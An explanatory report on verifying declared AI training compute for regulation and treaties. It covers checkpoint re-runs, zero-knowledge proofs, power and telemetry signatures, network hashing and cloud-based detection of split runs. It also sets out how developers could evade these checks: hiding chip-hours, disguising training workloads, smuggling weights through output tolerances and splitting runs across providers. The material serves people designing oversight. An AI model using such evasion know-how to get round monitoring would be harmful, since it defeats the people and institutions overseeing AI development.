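Computers store most numbers in training with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the sum. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on which part finishes first. The resulting differences between runs are tiny at first but grow as training continues. This is one reason to re-run short segments from saved checkpoints rather than long stretches.

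Different types of chip also add and round numbers differently, so the trusted cluster needs the same type of chip as the original run. Copying the original order of addition may still be difficult if the cluster has far fewer chips than the original run used.

The verifier can either tolerate the differences or eliminate them. A tolerance has to be larger than the normal variation between honest re-runs but much smaller than the difference between separately trained models. *SciCheck* sets the tolerance by re-running segments of the verifier's own model and multiplying the largest error by ten. For one type of image-recognition network, this gave tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, the recorded weights could be off by 84% of the distance they were supposed to move and still pass.

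Even a tight tolerance allows some deviation. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that the comparison reduces a huge set of weights to a single distance, so several different checkpoints may pass. Each re-run also begins from the developer's own checkpoint, so a developer could deviate slightly in every segment, and the deviations might add up over 10,000 segments without any segment failing. Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about this problem because, in some training experiments, the random variation from hardware was small compared with the signs of cheating.

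Eliminating the differences requires the chips to add in a fixed order. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) measured how much this slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s. Training took 1.6% longer with texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% longer with texts of 8,192 tokens. If the same rates applied to Run A, it would need another 0.2 to 1.0 million chip-hours.

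Making runs reproducible may slow training more for large models. Developers often split each layer of a large model across several chips in one server, and these chips must constantly combine their results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found two reproducible settings for this traffic. The better one cut the traffic's speed by 64%, which they think could add 6–10% to training time. They propose writing special software to avoid most of this slowdown.

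A fixed order doesn't prevent hardware faults. Chips sometimes produce a wrong number without reporting it, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of roughly one such silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At those rates, the 300 sampled segments of Run A would contain between 4 and 36 errors even if the developer was honest. Some might be too small to matter if the verifier allows a tolerance, but any of them could make a segment fail if the verifier requires exact matches. The verifier could repeat a failed segment to rule out an error in its own re-run, then check whether the developer's failures resemble known hardware faults. A developer could try to disguise tampering as such faults, and reliably telling the two apart is still an open problem.

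### Re-running reinforcement learning

Pretraining is easier to check because the data exist before the run starts. The attempts in Run B are generated during the run, so the developer can't put them all in a random order beforehand. Baker and colleagues suggest checking separately that a developer hasn't generated such data in a way that would help it forge the record.

A verifier could regenerate a sample of attempts from the relevant checkpoints, then use the logged attempts to repeat some of the weight updates. Model outputs are partly random, so the developer would have to record the random seed for each attempt, and it would also have to identify the grader. If the grader is itself a trained model, it needs its own training record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and coding tasks that a simple program can grade.

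Tools also make attempts harder to reproduce. A website search might return something different a month later, so the developer would have to save the original response. However, producing attempts is inference, and Baker and colleagues think that hardware randomness in inference can be controlled with little overhead. Inference would make up most of the computation in a run like Beam's.

### Results from SciCheck

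*SciCheck* tested spot-checks on three kinds of small neural network with up to 500,000 parameters. The verifier trained a reference model under the same settings to learn what statistics normal training produces. It then compared each submitted run with those statistics and re-ran ten random segments.

The dishonest runs either reversed the direction of part of each weight adjustment, trained on corrupted data, or skipped the end of training and filled in the record with copied statistics. The system rejected every run of the first two kinds. It accepted 31–47% of the runs that skipped a tenth of training, 2–4% of those that skipped three tenths, and none that skipped half. These rates are roughly what the sampling formula predicts, since ten checks miss a 10% fabrication about 35% of the time. Using 29 checks would catch it 95% of the time. The system also rejected 4.4% of honest runs of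 the image-recognition network, but no honest runs of the other two networks.

Almost all the accuracy came from the re-runs. The statistical comparison couldn't distinguish fabricated runs from honest ones, because the forger had copied statistics from genuine training. It was also the slower part. The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mostly because of the reference model, while re-running the ten segments never took more than 1.4 seconds. For a frontier model, a verifier would have to drop the reference model and find another way to set the tolerance.

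The study did not test forged records designed to pass a re-run, like those used in the attacks on proof-of-learning. Its detection rates therefore apply to fairly careless cheating.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. A developer could use one to prove that it had carried out a training step correctly without showing anyone the weights or the data, even inside a trusted cluster. But constructing the proof can take far more computation than the training.

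*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed by proving only fine-tuning done with LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains a small set of additional weights. The developer publishes hashes of the starting model, the dataset and the training settings. It then proves that each step used permitted data and followed the declared procedure, and combines the proofs into one.

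Proving one training step on texts of 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds for a smaller set of additional weights and 31.2 seconds for a set twice the size. At the faster rate, 10,000 steps proved one after another would take about 47 hours. Checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second. The method replaces normal chip arithmetic with approximations that are easier to prove, which raised the models' perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) by 2–3%. The experimental setup doesn't include the size of the base model, so these times are a poor guide to how long proofs would take for a frontier model. Akgül and colleagues think proofs for ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, still require too much computation.

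Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design for frontier pretraining that leaves the chips' normal arithmetic unchanged. The developer first publishes a hash of its training specification, dataset and starting weights. At every training step, it hashes selected intermediate results, while separate devices record hashes of the traffic between servers. Those devices make it harder to fabricate a run. An auditor can then challenge any step, and the developer repeats it and proves that a random sample of the numbers is correct.

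The sampling formula also applies within each step. If at least 1% of the numbers in an intermediate result are wrong, checking 4,605 of them has about a 10^−20 chance of missing the problem. This shortcut is the main reason the design looks affordable. Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate that earlier methods would cost about 500,000 times as much as training. The following figures are for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and a training budget of $100 million.

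| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible arithmetic | 1.6–8.2% of training cost | Measurements on the 7-billion-parameter model |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% of training cost | Estimate that assumes better software |
| Proofs for about 10,600 challenges, mostly small | 0.33% of training cost | Estimate |
| Proof of one complete training step | 7 hours on 1,024 chips | Estimate |
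| Development of a working prototype | About 36 months | Estimate |

Only the first row is based on measurements of training, and that model was nearly sixty times smaller. According to the paper, nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model with normal chip arithmetic. The first goal is a model with a million parameters, and failure there would mean redesigning the protocol. The current design also excludes reinforcement learning, mixtures of experts and training across several data centres. It might eventually cover Run A, but Run B would need further research.

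If the design works, it could also help enforce compute thresholds. Each proof would include a running total of the model's FLOP, and the developer couldn't produce a valid proof once the total exceeded the limit it declared at the start. Re-running segments in a trusted cluster requires far less new cryptography, so verifiers could probably begin with that and adopt proofs for developers who refuse to share their files.

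### Violations that a correct replay can miss

Even if every segment of Runs A and B replayed perfectly, the developer might have trained another model in the unexplained 0.6 million chip-hours. Shavit's snapshots would help, because a chip would save them during any run, but only if the verifier knew about the chip.

A correctly declared run can still be dangerous. If its data contain poisoned examples, or its grader rewards deception, the re-run will reproduce the harmful training exactly. However, the verifier can now examine data, code and weights that it has good reason to consider genuine. It might search the data for prohibited material or evaluate the final checkpoint inside the trusted cluster.

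To check the monitoring, the verifier could run the declared monitor on the regenerated attempts from Run B and see which it flags. But monitoring that only observes doesn't change the weights, so the verifier would need records from the time of the run to tell whether the monitor was on and whether anyone responded to its warnings.

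## Checking that declared uses add up to the cluster's capacity

The verifier has to compare totals to deal with the 0.6 million chip-hours missing from the developer's records, a method Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The verifier estimates how much computation the cluster performed, subtracts the declared work it has verified, and considers what the developer could have trained with the remainder. If the remainder is too small for any run that would break the rules, the verifier can accept it without knowing what it was used for.

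Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a similar procedure. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the register, and the data centre then argues that too few chip-hours are left for a violation. They warn that this last step is hard with most methods of classifying what chips are doing.

### What the remainder could have trained

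At 40% utilisation, 0.6 million chip-hours yield about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 9% of the EU's 10^25 threshold. By the parameter-based formula, that is enough to train a dense 10-billion-parameter model on 14.4 trillion tokens. A rule that applies only above 10^25 FLOP would not cover such a model, so a verifier enforcing that rule could accept the remainder.

The same remainder is more worrying under a rule against unmonitored reinforcement learning. It equals 12% of Run B's compute, and the developer could have used it for unmonitored reinforcement learning on Run B's checkpoint. The resulting model would have been trained with a total of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, almost all of it declared. The verifier should therefore compare the remainder with the smallest run that would break the rule, which may use much less compute than the threshold for a whole model.

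Remainders can also add up. A developer could save a secret checkpoint at the end of one 90-day period and continue training it in the next. At 0.6 million chip-hours per period, the total training compute would pass 10^25 FLOP after twelve periods, or about three years.

### Measuring the total

Chip-hours are the easiest total to measure. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on each server's power supply units, protected by tamper-evident packaging and cameras. Inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. A few standard meters could cover a whole data centre, but their readings would include the power used by cooling and other equipment. Metering every chip separately would be more precise but might require changes to the servers.

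If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider already has much of this information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that providers collect it for billing, service optimisation and fraud detection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers report each customer's total FLOP twice a year, either to accredited auditors or to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. Billing and utilisation records would support the reports.

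The total in FLOP is much less certain than the total in chip-hours, because a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90% and there is no simple way to measure it. Baker and colleagues give three methods for handling this uncertainty.

| Method | Total to explain | Amount that the declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed efficiency | Active chip-hours | Declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed model FLOP utilisation) |
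| Measured operations | Hardware operations, estimated from power and other readings | Declared model FLOP × (hardware FLOP utilisation ÷ model FLOP utilisation) |
| Physical signatures | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours in which the readings match those expected from a verified job |

Model FLOP exclude repeated operations. The verifier can calculate them with the parameter-based method or by re-running parts of the job with software that counts operations.

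### Assuming an efficient developer

Each chip in the example could perform 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per hour at peak speed. Run A's 1.73 × 10^25 FLOP therefore account for 12.0 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, but only 9.6 million at 50%.

Suppose the developer's engineers had reached 50% utilisation and kept it secret. They could finish Run A in 9.6 million chip-hours, report 12.0 million, and use the other 2.4 million to train something else. Those hours would yield about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 60% of Run B. The developer would have reported Run A's FLOP correctly, every re-run segment would match, and the reported chip-hours would still add up to the cluster's capacity.

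To prevent this, the verifier assumes the developer achieved high utilisation. But an honest developer that actually achieved 40% will then be unable to account for all its chip-hours. The next table applies different utilisation assumptions to the whole example cluster, where the declared work took 20.6 million chip-hours at a true utilisation of 40%.

| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours explained (millions) | Chip-hours unexplained (millions) | FLOP the unexplained hours could yield |
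|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20.6 | 0.6 | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| 45% | 18.3 | 2.9 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 16.5 | 4.7 | 8.5 × 10^24 |
| 60% | 13.7 | 7.5 | 1.6 × 10^25 |

If the verifier assumed 60% utilisation, an honest developer would appear to have had enough spare compute to train a secret model well above the EU threshold. The apparent surplus would be larger for less efficient developers. Beam's utilisation in steady pretraining was 21%, so a verifier who assumed 50% would accept only 42% of those chip-hours as accounted for.

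Baker and colleagues would base the assumed utilisation on the best known from similar jobs and clusters, refined by theoretical modelling. Developers commonly reach about 50% in training, so assuming 80% would be needlessly harsh. The verifier could also help an honest developer become more efficient. Between rival states, this would mean transferring technology, although the possible gains are limited.

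Timing the re-runs gives some further evidence about utilisation. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers may have to submit two versions of their code, one that is easy to inspect and one that runs at the original speed. A slow re-run would support a claim of low utilisation, but it wouldn't rule out a faster version that the developer never submitted. A small trusted cluster also can't reproduce all the communication delays between 10,000 chips.

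### Estimating operations from power

The verifier could instead estimate how many operations the chips performed from the electricity they used, but this is less accurate because the energy per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules per operation on Nvidia A100 chips. Most of the variation came from the number format. Even within one 16-bit format, the energy varied by a factor of two, mainly because some numbers make more transistors switch than others.

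The energy a chip uses to multiply numbers depends on the numbers, so a dishonest developer could do the declared work on numbers that take less energy and use the savings for hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues tested this with pairs of jobs that used the same total energy. The honest job multiplied numbers that take a lot of energy. The dishonest job performed the same number of declared operations on numbers that take less energy and added hidden 8-bit operations. The hidden work equaled as much as 41% of the chip's peak 16-bit throughput.

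They also calculated an upper limit on hidden work, which falls as the verifier learns or assumes more.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work possible, as a share of 16-bit peak capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Also how much energy the declared work takes, from re-running it | 34% |
| Also that the hidden work resembles one of two measured language-model workloads | 7.1% |
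| Also that the chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 5.9% |

The top figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster 8-bit format. To lower the limit to 34%, the verifier must know the chip's clock speed, and no method for checking that speed is ready to deploy. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the limit at about 100%. Even 5.9% of the example cluster's peak capacity over 90 days would be 4.6 × 10^24 operations, about five times what the 0.6 million unexplained chip-hours could yield.

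These limits are deliberately pessimistic because they assume that every factor favours the developer at once. They also come from tests on single chips, using the chips' own energy counters, and may not carry over to a whole data centre. Still, a power reading alone is too weak to support a claim that a developer did no large-scale hidden work.

Repeated operations cause another problem for this method. If Run A's software repeated the whole forward pass, the chips would perform 2.3 × 10^25 operations to complete 1.73 × 10^25 FLOP of unique work. A verifier who ignored the repeats would wrongly suspect the developer of hiding 5.8 × 10^24 operations. If the verifier allowed for them, a developer that had avoided repeats could hide that many operations of undeclared work. The rules could forbid repetition, but Baker and colleagues expect this to make training substantially less efficient.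 Inference doesn't normally repeat operations, so the method works better for the synthetic data and the attempts in Run B than for Run A.

### Matching physical signatures

The verifier can also check whether a chip's power use over time looks like the declared job. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one Nvidia H200. A probe clamped to the chip's power supply recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip generated text, read prompts, sat idle, trained a small model or did other work. Kimpson then built a detector using only recordings of the permitted work (generating text, reading prompts and idling), so it needed no examples of cheating.

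The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, short bursts of training alternated with permitted inference. The detector caught all 188 bursts, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but at that rate a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day.

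Kimpson's results don't transfer directly to the example cluster, because the permitted work in that study included no training. Runs A and B take up 79% of the cluster's time, so a detector there would have to tell hidden training from declared training, which is probably much harder.

The verifier also has to make the reference recordings on the developer's hardware. If it leaves out a type of permitted work, the mistake usually becomes obvious. When idle time was missing from the recordings, Kimpson's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. But if the developer secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector may learn to accept training. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one disguised run completely, without raising any false alarms. The verifier could test the detector with some known training, but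 this detector still recognised ordinary training and would have passed. It would be safer for the verifier to control what runs during the recording.

A power meter for the whole facility would be easier to install. During a large training run, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the facility's power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre whose operator had declared that it was running inference. Their detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs over a day.

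In small-scale tests, disguising a training run by varying its steps so much also meant that it needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. If those figures held for large models, 0.6 million hidden chip-hours would do the work of only 0.16 to 0.31 million. However, the simulated training run used 90% of the power that went to AI workloads. A hidden run on 278 of the example cluster's 10,000 chips would have a far fainter power pattern, and Run A would produce a similar pattern at the same time.

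Telemetry, the software readings from the chips themselves, is easier to collect than current measurements from a probe. But the developer controls the chips, and disguising workloads also reduces the accuracy of this method. Kimpson and colleagues cite a classifier that identified training from telemetry with 98.2% accuracy, which fell to 43–87% for the hardest disguised workloads.

Baker and colleagues note that a developer might also compress a declared job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its expected signature, and they recommend testing whether this is possible. They still consider signatures a useful supplement to efficiency assumptions, because a secret change that raised Run A's utilisation to 50% might also alter its power pattern.

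### Padding, lost time and other computing

A developer can gain hidden chip-hours by making declared work look larger than it was. For example, it might declare a program full of pointless calculations, run a leaner version that gives the same result, and use the saved chip-hours for something else. A re-run of the declared program would still match the reported result. To catch this, Baker and colleagues suggest searching the code for unused calculations, checking whether the model performs as well as its declared compute would predict, and requiring intermediate results to match too. They expect the code and performance checks to be the hardest.

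Declaring the same job twice is a simpler version of this trick. If both entries have the same starting checkpoint, data and final checkpoint, their hashes will match and reveal the duplicate. The developer might reply that it did run the job twice. Re-running the job can't test that claim, because it shows what the job produces but not how many times the developer ran it. A verifier could refuse to count exact repeats unless logs made at the time explain them.

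Some repeats are legitimate, since a run that crashes has to restart from its last checkpoint. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses Meta's records from training Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the example cluster would have about 430 failures in 90 days. If each failure stopped all 10,000 chips for a little over eight minutes, they would account for all 0.6 million unexplained chip-hours. This is a plausible innocent explanation, but a developer could also use it as an excuse. To make that harder, the verifier can compare the developer's failure rate with those of similar clusters and require the platform to log each failure as it happens.

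Idle chips use much less power than busy ones, so meters can support the developer's claim of 0.4 million idle chip-hours. The A100s that Kimpson and colleagues tested drew between 63 and 96 watts when idle. The higher figure came immediately after a heavy job, so a verifier should expect some variation even among idle chips.

The same chips can also run climate simulations or financial models, and power readings alone can't reliably distinguish these from AI training. Without further checks, a developer could easily declare hidden training as a climate simulation. Baker and colleagues suggest moving non-AI jobs to other types of chip where possible. Otherwise, the verifier could inspect the code, look at how data moves between chips, or develop a separate re-running procedure for each kind of job. If the work isn't sensitive, the developer could show it to the verifier.

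### Lessons from nuclear material accountancy

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states have diverted uranium or plutonium from civilian facilities. According to the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials*, the purpose of accounting for the material is to detect and deter such diversion. Inspectors compare the amount a facility should have, according to its books, with the amount it physically has. The difference is material unaccounted for, or MUF. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the equation as:

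MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. For example, a plant that starts with 100 kg, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and ends with 118 kg has a MUF of 2 kg.

If a facility handles only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero and inspectors should investigate any other result. At a plant that processes powders or liquids, measurement errors produce some MUF even if nobody has taken anything. Inspectors therefore estimate the standard deviation that these errors would cause (σ) and typically raise an alarm if MUF exceeds 2σ or 3σ. If the errors are normally distributed, a 2σ limit gives a false alarm in about 2% of honest periods and a 3σ limit in about 0.1%.

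The same test would work for a cluster if the verifier could measure its use precisely. Suppose σ is 1% of the example cluster's capacity, or 0.22 million chip-hours. A developer that hid 0.6 million chip-hours would exceed the 2σ limit 78% of the time. If σ were 5%, the chance would be 7%. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* likewise explains that a loss at a nuclear plant is hard to detect when it is small compared with the standard deviation.

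Checking many periods together makes repeated diversion easier to detect, because random errors partly cancel while the diverted compute adds up. But detection may still come too late. With σ at 5%, a developer that hid 0.6 million chip-hours in each of twelve periods would, on average, still be just below the 2σ limit for the combined total, and by then it could have used more than 10^25 FLOP on a secret model.

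The largest error in compute accounting may be systematic. A developer that deliberately under-reports its utilisation creates an error in its own favour every time, which averaging cannot remove. Nuclear operators can also falsify their figures, so inspectors re-measure a sample of the material themselves.

An inspector who doubts a uranium balance can weigh the stock again, but a verifier can't re-measure compute, because nobody can store a chip-hour. The inventories at the start and end of each period are always zero, so the equation becomes capacity minus declared use. This helps the verifier in one way, because a developer can't save up idle chip-hours for a secret run later. But the sensors have to be in place before the chips run, and the verifier has to treat any gap in their readings as unexplained time. Because a checkpoint is only a file, the product of hidden computation is also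 much easier to conceal than uranium.

### Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

Because totals have such wide margins of error, some researchers also want to record a data centre's network traffic. The design by Cankaya and colleagues works as follows.

1. Devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world hash the traffic that passes through.
2. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the developer keeps the data.
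3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The developer sends the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the declared job and checks that it produces the same output.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Simple optical splitters copy the light signal in a cable, so the developer can confirm that the verifier's device sends out only correct hashes. The verifier can check the developer's equipment in the same way.

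The design is meant to stop a developer from getting the results of hidden work out of the building, but it doesn't prevent the hidden work itself. If the developer of the example cluster secretly trained a model and used it only inside the cluster, perhaps to generate data for Run B, the model would not have to cross the monitored cables. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want other checks on how the chips were used, such as accounting for their output and monitoring the network inside the data centre.

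The system is designed mainly for data centres that serve language models to customers, and it relies on guards or sensors to prevent any other communication with the outside. The developer must also keep all the recorded data for as long as the agreement requires. For 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, the worst-case estimate is 200 petabytes of hashes and 1,260 petabytes of data per year. Hard drives for the data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Grouping messages before hashing them and storing the data more efficiently could reduce these amounts by several orders of magnitude.

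Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Financial exchanges and military networks already use similar components, but nobody has yet tested the complete system.

A developer might still hide information within legitimate traffic. The device removes many opportunities to do this by rewriting unneeded details and sending messages on a fixed schedule. The largest remaining gap is in the models' answers, because the verifier has to tolerate small differences between the original and the re-run. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, this gap would be large enough to smuggle out an entire model. Making inference exactly reproducible would close most of it.

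*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes how the verifier can measure and limit this gap. All traffic passes through a device that records commitments to it, and the verifier regularly challenges the developer to explain a randomly chosen output. The developer must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted that output well. In information theory, an event with probability p carries −log2(p) bits. If the permitted model gave a token a probability of 50%, the token could carry one bit of hidden information. At 99%, it could carry about 0.014 bits, so a thousand such tokens could carry about 14 bits.

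The developer could run this check in an enclosure the verifier controls, or the verifier could run it in one the developer controls. Zero-knowledge proofs are a third possibility. The paper includes a plan for a prototype but no results from one.

Naci Cankaya, who led the work on hashed traffic, has since proposed a broader system for agreements between rival states. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that totals aren't enough for many of the rules states might want. A country could stay within its FLOP limit and still use an approved model for a forbidden purpose. The system would therefore capture enough evidence to identify every AI job and the hardware that ran it.

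Network devices would again supply most of the evidence. The checks would take place in an isolated room inside the developer's facility, where each side would have its own computers, and no result would leave until both sides' computers agreed. The system has to work with existing chips. Cankaya wants it to be deployable in weeks or months, with a target cost of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. The system also depends on extensive physical security, including continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the building and random inspections of the equipment.

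Cankaya thinks the system can work without making every violation impossible. A state that wants to keep its cheating secret has to avoid detection every time, so random checks can deter it if the probability of detection multiplied by the damage from exposure is greater than the expected gain from cheating. This works only if the verifier can tell cheating from malfunction. A mismatched hash might come from a secret job, faulty software or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. The working paper calls for tests to find common causes of false alarms and an agreed procedure for investigating them, but leaves the details open.

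A commenter on Cankaya's draft objected that an investigation procedure can't fix a detector with too many false positives. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day. If it wrongly flagged one job in 100,000, every million jobs would produce ten false alarms, and a state caught cheating could claim that its case was another.

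## Runs split across providers or moved to unrecorded hardware

A cluster's accounts can balance even if part of a training run happens elsewhere. Suppose the developer rents chips from two cloud providers and trains the first half of Run A with one and the second half with the other. Each provider bills for every chip-hour it supplies, so neither has unexplained chip-hours. Each half uses about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, but the whole run uses 1.7 × 10^25, which is above it. The EU's rules count both halves toward one model, but a regulator can apply those rules only if someone holds both providers' records.

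Researchers call splitting up a training run "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting a payment to keep each part below the amount a bank must report. A developer can divide a run over time or across accounts, companies and clouds. It can also do part of the work on unrecorded chips.

### What cloud providers already record

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud providers act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, much as banks do in detecting money laundering. Providers would keep records on their largest customers, check what those customers declare, and cut off their access where the law required it. The providers' billing and maintenance records already contain most of the necessary data.

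| Record | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips rented, and for how long | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use, and traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by running the job less efficiently |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some do | Partly, by running the job less efficiently |
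| Code, training data and settings | No | Not applicable |

Because of the last row, a provider can estimate who used how much compute, and roughly for what, but can't tell whether the customer screened its data or monitored Run B. Evidence about the safety procedure still has to come from signed records or re-runs.

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers check the identity of customers who rent enough chips to train a leading model, as banks do for high-risk clients. This would include finding out who ultimately owns the company. Few customers rent that many chips, so providers could check each one thoroughly.

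The provider would also classify these customers' jobs. It would list the hardware configurations that can train a leading model efficiently, collect readings from known jobs on them, and use those readings to set thresholds or train a classifier. A customer who wanted one of those configurations would declare what it was for. The provider would compare the declaration with readings from the customer's job, and staff would follow up on unclear cases. In one research dataset, classifiers told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that a 5% error rate may still be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

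They also suggest that splitting would be difficult, because a new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would have to divide a next-generation run among more than ten providers, and there may not be ten with enough chips. That argument does not apply to Run A, which is only 1.7 times the EU threshold and needs just two providers.

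### Adding up the pieces

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) is the most detailed study of the problem and covers three forms of evasion. In sequential splitting, each job starts from the weights the previous job produced. In parallel splitting, several jobs train copies of the model on different data and periodically exchange updates. In masking, the customer makes training look like something else, such as serving a model to users or forecasting the weather.

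Seferis and Fist's method rests on five assumptions. The first is that fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a leading model. The next three are that these providers can measure each job's size without looking at its code or data, can verify who their customers are, and report large jobs to one another or to a regulator, though such reporting is only partial today. The last is that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because otherwise newer models will overtake its own. Seferis and Fist therefore consider the method successful if it forces an evader to spend three years or more on training.

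The method has four steps.

1. For each job, the provider calculates the total computation, the rate of computation and the speed of the connections between machines.
2. A job counts as training if the customer says so or if it exceeds set limits on all three measures. If it exceeds only one or two, it counts as potential training.
3. For each customer, the provider or regulator adds up such jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran in parallel and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
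4. If the combined total or rate is above the limit, someone inspects the jobs.

The limit on total computation in step 2 must be well below the legal threshold, or the pieces of a split run would never reach step 3. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP for a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

The rate limit makes sequential splitting hard. If a run must not reach 10^25 FLOP in less than three years, the limit is about 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP per second, or 264 of the example cluster's chips. Run A uses 10,000 chips, 38 times the limit. The first provider could therefore flag the run during its first half, without knowing that a second provider existed.

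The drawback is that every customer with more than 264 chips on work that might be training would face an inspection. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the figure would be about 2,640 chips. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect few companies to be involved. But the limits would also catch anyone who serves a popular model to the public, since that takes a lot of compute. Step 3 adds up a customer's sequential jobs even if they trained different models, so an honest developer of several small models would have to show that the models were separate.

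Seferis and Fist argue that masking is limited because a customer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the computation, speed or bandwidth that training needs. This argument holds for the crude limits in step 2, but to reduce false alarms a provider also needs to distinguish training from other large jobs, and masking can interfere with that. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested 20 families of disguise against a telemetry classifier. Dividing a job among up to eight chips barely helped to hide it, since the classifier still identified at least 99.6% of such jobs. But the classifier caught less than 90% of the training in five of the families, and it mistook about 3% of other work for training.

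Parallel jobs are detectable as long as they exchange a lot of data. Copies of a model normally share updates after every training step. With 400-gigabyte updates and 100,000 steps, each copy would send 40 petabytes. Seferis and Fist would set the data limit a few orders of magnitude lower, perhaps at 40 terabytes. The method fails in one case they identify, parallel training with almost no communication. Such training would be even harder to detect if the developer could use a hundred small jobs rather than ten large ones.

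These conclusions all follow from the assumptions, and Seferis and Fist report no trial with real cloud records. The weakest assumption is probably the one about customer identity. The method adds up each customer's jobs separately, so a developer that rented through many companies, each with 250 chips, could keep every account below the rate limit. Investigators would have to discover the common owner or notice data passing between the accounts.

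Technical trends could also weaken the method. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If regulators lowered a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to keep pace, the number of chips that triggers an inspection would fall from 2,640 to about 290 in two years, and many more customers would face one. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also cheaply remove its safety training, using far too little compute to reach any of these limits.

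### Training over slow connections

Seferis and Fist doubted that low-communication training would work for large models, because the experiments they knew of involved at most a billion parameters. A 2026 run over the internet has since produced Covenant-72B, a model with about 73 billion parameters. Such runs use methods like DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes.

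One proposed safeguard is to limit the speed of the connections between machines. Serving a model needs little communication between them because each copy answers its own users. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate that ordinary training needs about 100,000 times as much for a model with 671 billion parameters. They tried the idea on two machines with two chips each.

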